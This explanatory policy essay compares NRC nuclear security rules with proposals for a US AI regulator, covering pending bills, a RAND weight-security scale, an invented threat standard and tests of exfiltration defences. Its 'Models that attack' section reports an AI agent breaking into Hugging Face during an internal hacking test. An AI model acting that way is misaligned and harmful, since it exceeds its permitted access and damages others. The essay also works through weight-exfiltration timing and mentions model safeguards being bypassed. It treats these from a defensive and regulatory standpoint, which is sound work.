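On 17 November the NRC published a rule that limits the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the reviews the agency considers legally necessary. The Vanguard USA reported that the committee's reviews will not cover matters the NRC calls unrelated or tangential to a plant's safety, including threat assessment, physical security and mock attacks. The committee also loses its power to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The commissioners can still ask it for a particular study.

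The NRC issued this as a "direct final rule", a procedure agencies use for changes they expect nobody to seriously oppose. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant adverse comments by 17 December. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the rule, saying it reflected the committee's mission to advise on the safety of new reactors.

Most of the committee's members were chosen for their knowledge of reactors, so it may never have been the best judge of how many terrorists to expect. But the NRC's own proposal of June 2026 ties physical security closely to safety, because it would exempt some plants from most security requirements if attackers could not cause a large release. Showing that they could not requires knowing how pumps, fuel and containment buildings behave when equipment fails, which is the committee's speciality. The NRC should at least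 ask the committee to review the first few analyses, since outsiders will probably not be able to see the details.

#### Data from military reactors

In October 2026 the NRC finished a rule that lets companies cite the Energy Department's or the military's earlier authorisation and testing of a reactor as evidence that their design's safety features work. The NRC says applicants must explain how the evidence meets its requirements and address any differences, such as a new site or a changed design. Executive Order 14300 had directed the agency to focus on new risks and not revisit those that the other departments had addressed.

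The NRC received nearly 140 distinct comments. Opponents included the Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy bodies from Oregon and New York. FedScoop reported that critics feared the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight, because some of the departments' data might be classified. The NRC replied that it was not delegating its decisions to any other agency and would still review every application independently. It also added a provision confirming that its safety standards had not changed.

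This settles who decides, but not who can check the decision. NRC engineers with the right clearances could examine classified test results if the departments hand them over. A citizens' group that wanted to challenge the same results would need a lawyer and an expert with clearances, and would then have to prove their need to know. If the group failed, the public would have to rely on the NRC's review of evidence produced by another part of the government, one that had wanted the reactor built.

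## What an AI regulator could take from the NRC

At the start of December 2026, no federal agency licensed advanced AI developers or was required to approve their security plans. Several members of Congress want to change that.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the body that most resembles the NRC. Their September 2026 bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write safety rules, and would require developers to get federal approval before deploying an advanced system. It would halt development of the most advanced systems until the rules were ready, according to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The bill would also permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, which goes well beyond anything the NRC does to reactors.

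Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have an existing department, the Department of Energy, run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over what the department asked for, which could include a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run a copy of the model. A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley's office complained that the technology's risks "continue to grow unchecked and underreported".

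The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would only require developers to cooperate with testing, so unlike a licensing system, it would allow them to release a model that did badly in the tests. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, which might include licensing.

Other members prefer the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026, would create an under secretary for AI security who could license independent organisations to assess AI companies (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The developers themselves would not be licensed. But the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to stop work that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", even on a model used only inside a company (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects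 For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The NRC has a similar power to issue orders that take effect immediately. Senate negotiators have also drafted a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

### The objections

President Trump opposes strict AI regulation. In September, after several heads of AI companies called for slower development, he wrote that strong rules would drive their firms "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws could already deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Those laws may work well for faulty products, but they would do little about a foreign spy who steals a model, because nobody could realistically sue him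 and the people he harms may not be the company's customers.

The industry worries about cost and inconsistency. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge" (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). CCIA wants a single national standard.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials who help decide which firms get early access to a model could use that power against companies in conflict with the administration. His remarks, which appear in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, concerned a voluntary scheme. A licensing agency would have far more power to abuse. The Defense Department had already labelled the AI company Anthropic a supply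 chain risk, which Anthropic was contesting in court. A bipartisan commission like the NRC's offers some protection against such abuse, but Executive Order 14300 showed that a president can still strongly influence one.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has studied how that pressure affects nuclear regulation. Guerra and Khlaaf argued in the institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that AI's demand for electricity was becoming an excuse to weaken nuclear safety rules. If AI companies can help weaken another industry's regulation, they could presumably do the same to their own.

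### Oversight in late 2026

Federal oversight of AI is mostly voluntary. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, agencies measure models' hacking abilities with a classified test. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

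*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News). The NRC does not disclose the number of attackers a plant must face, but it publishes the rule around that number, so people can at least argue about what is missing.

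The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, also evaluates models. Congress has never formally authorised it, though a draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan issued in June 2026 would do so, with up to $100 million a year for three years (FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). Without its own statute, the centre can test what companies choose to give it but cannot make them fix anything.

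On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

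Five days later Trump put Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It will review how companies report hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond under its existing powers (Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*). The force coordinates policy and has no licensing role. Clayton says the government will promote AI and its safety together, as it once did with aviation. Congress tried that arrangement with nuclear power by having the Atomic Energy Commission both promote and regulate it, but ended it in 1974 by taking regulation away from the commission.

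Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte. Her new version would let states keep stricter laws and make companies disclose when they use AI to build better AI. Trump can veto any such bill, so an AI regulator is still some way off.

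### A staff that turns intelligence into requirements

An AI regulator would need to know who is trying to steal or misuse models, and most of that information is secret. The NRC handled a similar problem by having a small group with security clearances read other agencies' intelligence and tell the commissioners what licensees should prepare for.

Suppose the FBI learned that a foreign service had bribed a data centre technician to copy files from a server. The AI regulator's analysts would ask what the NRC usually asks: who had used this method, how often, and whether somebody could use it against an American AI laboratory. If the method seemed likely to recur, they might recommend that no single employee be able to copy a model's weights. The laboratories would receive the requirement, but only people with clearances would see the details of the incident behind it.

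An AI regulator would need to change the NRC's question about where a weapon has been used. NRC analysts give less weight to weapons from foreign war zones, but a hacker can attack a laboratory in California from almost anywhere, so the country where they first used a technique is much less informative.

The outside auditors in the White House accord cannot easily do this job. They can check whether a company's controls work as intended, but without access to intelligence they may not know whether the company has planned for the right attacker. Representative Josh Gottheimer similarly argued in November that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

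The analysts would also need a legal right to the intelligence. When another agency decides what a regulator needs to know, the regulator's staff can struggle to see relevant files, as James Conran did with the file on missing uranium. The law could give the regulator's head a right to relevant files and require any agency that withholds one to explain why to the intelligence committees in Congress. The analysts should also finish their first assessment before they hear what the industry can afford. The NRC's analysts did not do this in 2003.

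### A threat standard for model weights

The regulator could then write its own version of the NRC's design basis threat. Protecting model weights is the natural place to start, because anyone who steals them can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards.

Much of the discussion of weight security uses a scale from the research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) describes five security levels, each defined by the attackers a developer could probably stop.

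| RAND level | Attackers | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for a few days |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person for a few weeks |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals for several months, with up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' routine operations | 100 people for a year, with up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states' top priorities | 1,000 people for years, with up to $1 billion |

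RAND's scale resembles the threat standard because it defines the attacker first and then the defence needed. But it was advice, so companies could choose a level or ignore the scale. Google DeepMind later used the levels in its recommendations for protecting dangerous models. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened security for its Claude Opus 4 model, mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers. It did not claim that it could stop a foreign state that specifically targeted it.

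An AI regulator would have to set a binding minimum standard for security. It could not simply copy the NRC's enemy-of-the-United-States rule, which excuses reactor owners from defending against foreign governments, because those governments are the most serious threat to AI laboratories and among the most likely to steal from them.

The regulator would do better to follow the NRC's 2007 rule and define the threat by what attackers can do, regardless of who sponsors them. An AI company would then have to stop attacks that use a stolen password or a bribed employee, even if a foreign intelligence service was responsible. The state would deal with methods that no private company could reasonably defeat.

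#### A worked example

The following draft standard is invented, and sets the company's share at roughly RAND's level 3, with a few additions.

| Kind of attack | The company must stop | The state's share begins with |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | A team of ten professionals working for six months, who know one software flaw that the maker has not discovered | Several such flaws used together, or attacks through national telephone and internet networks |
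| Insiders | Any two employees working together, including an administrator | A foreign service that threatens employees' relatives abroad |
| Suppliers | A malicious update to commercial software | Chips that somebody altered before delivery |
| Break-ins | Burglars who try to remove a server | An armed assault by a foreign force |
| AI agents | Many copies of a publicly available model, attacking at the same time | Agents based on a secret foreign model that is much more capable |

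The regulator would publish the kinds of attack but not the numbers. It would share the numbers with the laboratory's security staff, who need them to design the defences.

If an attack exceeded the threat standard, the company would still have to detect it, slow it down and call for help. The law would also have to name who must respond. For instance, the NSA might have to warn laboratories about altered chips, and the FBI might have to send investigators within a few hours. Nuclear plants have no such guarantee for attacks that exceed their own threat standard.

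A company can calculate how long a thief would need to steal a model's weights. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabyte a second, sending out a full copy takes about 23 days. The thief could probably compress the copy to a quarter of its size with some loss of quality, cutting the time to just under six days. If the company notices and cuts the connection within 14 hours, he leaves with about a tenth of the compressed model, which is of little use.

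The NRC's staff used the same logic in 1976, when they wanted barriers and guards to hold attackers off until help arrived. Limiting output has similar weaknesses. A popular AI service sends its users a lot of text, so it may need a higher limit or many separate channels. A thief who controlled ten such channels could take the whole compressed model in those 14 hours, so a standard that limited each channel but not the total would protect very little.

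Where to draw the line is a matter of judgment. A small company might not be able to afford defences against ten professionals, and in 2003 the NRC accepted similar arguments about cost from power plants. An AI regulator has a better option, which is to tie the standard to how dangerous the model is. A developer that could not afford the defences would not be allowed to hold weights above a certain level of danger, or would have to keep them at a better-protected company's data centre.

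### Testing the defences

The NRC's mock attacks revealed weaknesses that inspectors had not found in security plans. A similar test for AI laboratories could use a harmless file the same size as the real model weights, stored on the company's system behind the same protections. A government-approved team would try to copy the file without being caught. If the team succeeded, the company would have to fix the weaknesses the team had used.

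This would be easier than a mock assault on a power plant. Nobody would have to fire blanks or bring in a second squad of guards, so the testers could come without warning and return every few months. Only the company's leaders and one or two referees would have to know about a test in advance, so it could be kept from the people watching for intruders.

Most current proposals deal with a different kind of test. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, Energy Department testers with skills comparable to those of "sophisticated malicious actors" would try to get past a model's safeguards. That would show whether a user could get dangerous help from the model, but not whether a thief could steal it. A regulator needs both kinds of test, because a company could do well in one and badly in the other.

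The regulator should also choose the testers, and could charge every laboratory a fee to pay for them. Under the White House accord, the company works with its own outside auditor, who may want to be hired again. The FRONTIER Act would help, because an auditor could lose its licence for careless work, but the company might still look for the most lenient one. The NRC had the same conflict of interest with mock attackers from the nuclear industry, and is about to make it worse by letting plants run their own exercises.

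### A protected category for dangerous results

Tests of both kinds produce information that could help an attacker. For example, a tester might find a set of questions that leads a model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. If the government classified those questions, most of the engineers who have to fix the model could not read them. Without any legal protection, only company policy and private contracts would keep the questions from spreading.

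Safeguards Information, the NRC's protected but unclassified category, solved a similar problem for plant security plans. An AI version might cover the following:

- questions and methods that get dangerous help from a model
- the harmful parts of the model's answers
- unrepaired weaknesses in a laboratory's defences
- the secret numbers in the threat standard.

The secrecy law should not cover the fact that a model failed a test, the general kind of danger, or what the company did about it. Otherwise companies could use the law to hide embarrassing results, much as a label that had no basis in statute helped hide the uranium spill at Erwin.

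An AI law could copy the limits Congress put on Safeguards Information in section 147, including the test of significant harm and review by the courts. It could also make the protection expire a set time after the company repairs the weakness, unless the regulator renews it.

Outside researchers are a harder case for AI than for nuclear power, because anyone with an account can discover a way around a chatbot's safeguards, while almost nobody can learn a power plant's alarm layout without access to the plant. A law that stopped these researchers from publishing their own findings would raise serious free-speech questions. It would also discourage them from looking for weaknesses, which would leave more for criminals to find. The category of protected information would be safer if it applied only to the regulator, the companies, and those who receive the information from them.

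### Where the comparison breaks down

#### Copies leave nothing missing

Material accounting, one of the NRC's main defences against insiders, has no direct equivalent for AI models. Careful accounts may eventually reveal that uranium is missing from a plant, but copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

A laboratory can instead keep records of who opened the weights and how much data left the building. These are useful, but an administrator who can steal the weights may also be able to alter the records, so someone else would have to hold a copy of them. Stolen weights are also much harder to recover than stolen uranium. Police can seize uranium, but once a model has spread, they can never be sure they have found every copy. An AI regulator therefore has more reason than the NRC to spend money on preventing theft.

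#### Models that attack

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach began during an internal test in which OpenAI had prompted its models to look for advanced ways to hack. A nuclear reactor can fail and harm people nearby, but it can't break into another company's systems.

The threat standard is written for an attacker who wants to reach something dangerous and must get past guards to do so. With an AI agent, the dangerous thing may itself be the attacker, and it starts inside the laboratory's defenses. The nearest idea in the NRC's rules is the active insider, an employee who helps an attack. A regulator could require laboratories to treat their own agents as potential active insiders, giving each one access only to what its task requires and monitoring what it does. That would be a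 good start, but a laboratory can't check an agent's past as a plant can check an employee's, and an agent might make a thousand copies of itself overnight.

Lawmakers can also miss these cases when they rely on familiar categories. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. But the bill excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face breach started in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would be more useful in such a case because they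 extend to internal use.

#### Speed

The NRC took seven and a half years after September 11, 2001 to finalize its new power-plant rules. In April 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. If criminals obtained such a model, the line in the invented standard would immediately be out of date, because hackers who could exploit several unknown flaws would no longer be rare enough to leave to the state.

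The NRC's faster tools, which are immediate orders and changes to the secret details of the threat standard, would suit AI oversight. But outsiders cannot check the changes, as the citizens' group in the Catawba case discovered. An AI law should therefore make such orders expire after a year or two unless the regulator turns them into public rules.

Congress could also slow the regulator down by writing too much detail into the statute. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could not change the definition of an advanced system until both houses had approved the new one. If developers found ways to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, those models would not have to be tested until Congress approved a new definition.

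#### No licence to withhold

The NRC inherited a licensing system, so it could make security a condition of running a reactor. An AI regulator would have to impose its first rules on companies that already have models, customers and a lot of money.

The government may have more power than it seems. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards. Mills writes for a small news site, so the claim needs better confirmation. Even if it is right, an export licence controls who may receive a model abroad, which makes it poorly suited to setting rules for how a US laboratory guards its servers.

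Congress could bar companies from training or deploying models above a certain level of danger until the regulator approved a security plan for them. This power would be narrower than licensing every developer. Most of the NRC's security work depends on a power of this kind, and without it a threat standard for AI would be advisory, like RAND's scale.

### A security agency or a joint body

One could argue from this comparison that a security agency should do the whole job. The NSA already knows a lot about foreign hackers, has cleared staff, and decides which models the June order covers. It would not have to ask another agency for a file, as the NRC did in the 1970s. The argument is stronger for AI than it was for the NRC, because foreign intelligence services are a larger part of the threat to AI than to nuclear plants.

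But the NSA is poorly suited to much of a regulator's work. It has little experience of public rulemaking or hearings, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was treating companies fairly. The White House's refusal to publish even its voluntary framework adds to that concern. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it might want to use AI hacking skills that a regulator would want to restrict.

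The Energy Department has a stronger claim than the NSA to expertise in dangerous technology in general, because it has guarded weapons material and tested its own defences for decades. It also set a tougher threat standard for its sites than the NRC set for power plants. But those sites belong to the government, and the department has little experience making unwilling private companies pay for security.

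Under Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November, the Commerce Department would write the rules in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, or up to 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment.

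This is the most promising of the current designs, but it has two flaws. The first is that the company could release the model if the government missed its deadline. A deadline is fair to companies, which should not have to wait for years, but an understaffed office could let a dangerous model through by being late. It would be safer to let a senior official extend the review for a stated reason.

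The other flaw is the choice of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. By May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report, though none had shipped. Some of those sales may have been defensible, but a department under pressure to help the industry sell will find it hard to tell that industry to stop. An independent commission could take over the Commerce Department's role in the bill and leave the NSA's role unchanged.

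The commission should also make the final decision. If a company must do whatever the NSA recommends, the NSA is the regulator in practice. NRC commissioners can reject their own threat analysts' advice, and sometimes do. AI commissioners could vote on the NSA's recommendations in the same way, provided they had to record their reasons and show them to Congress.
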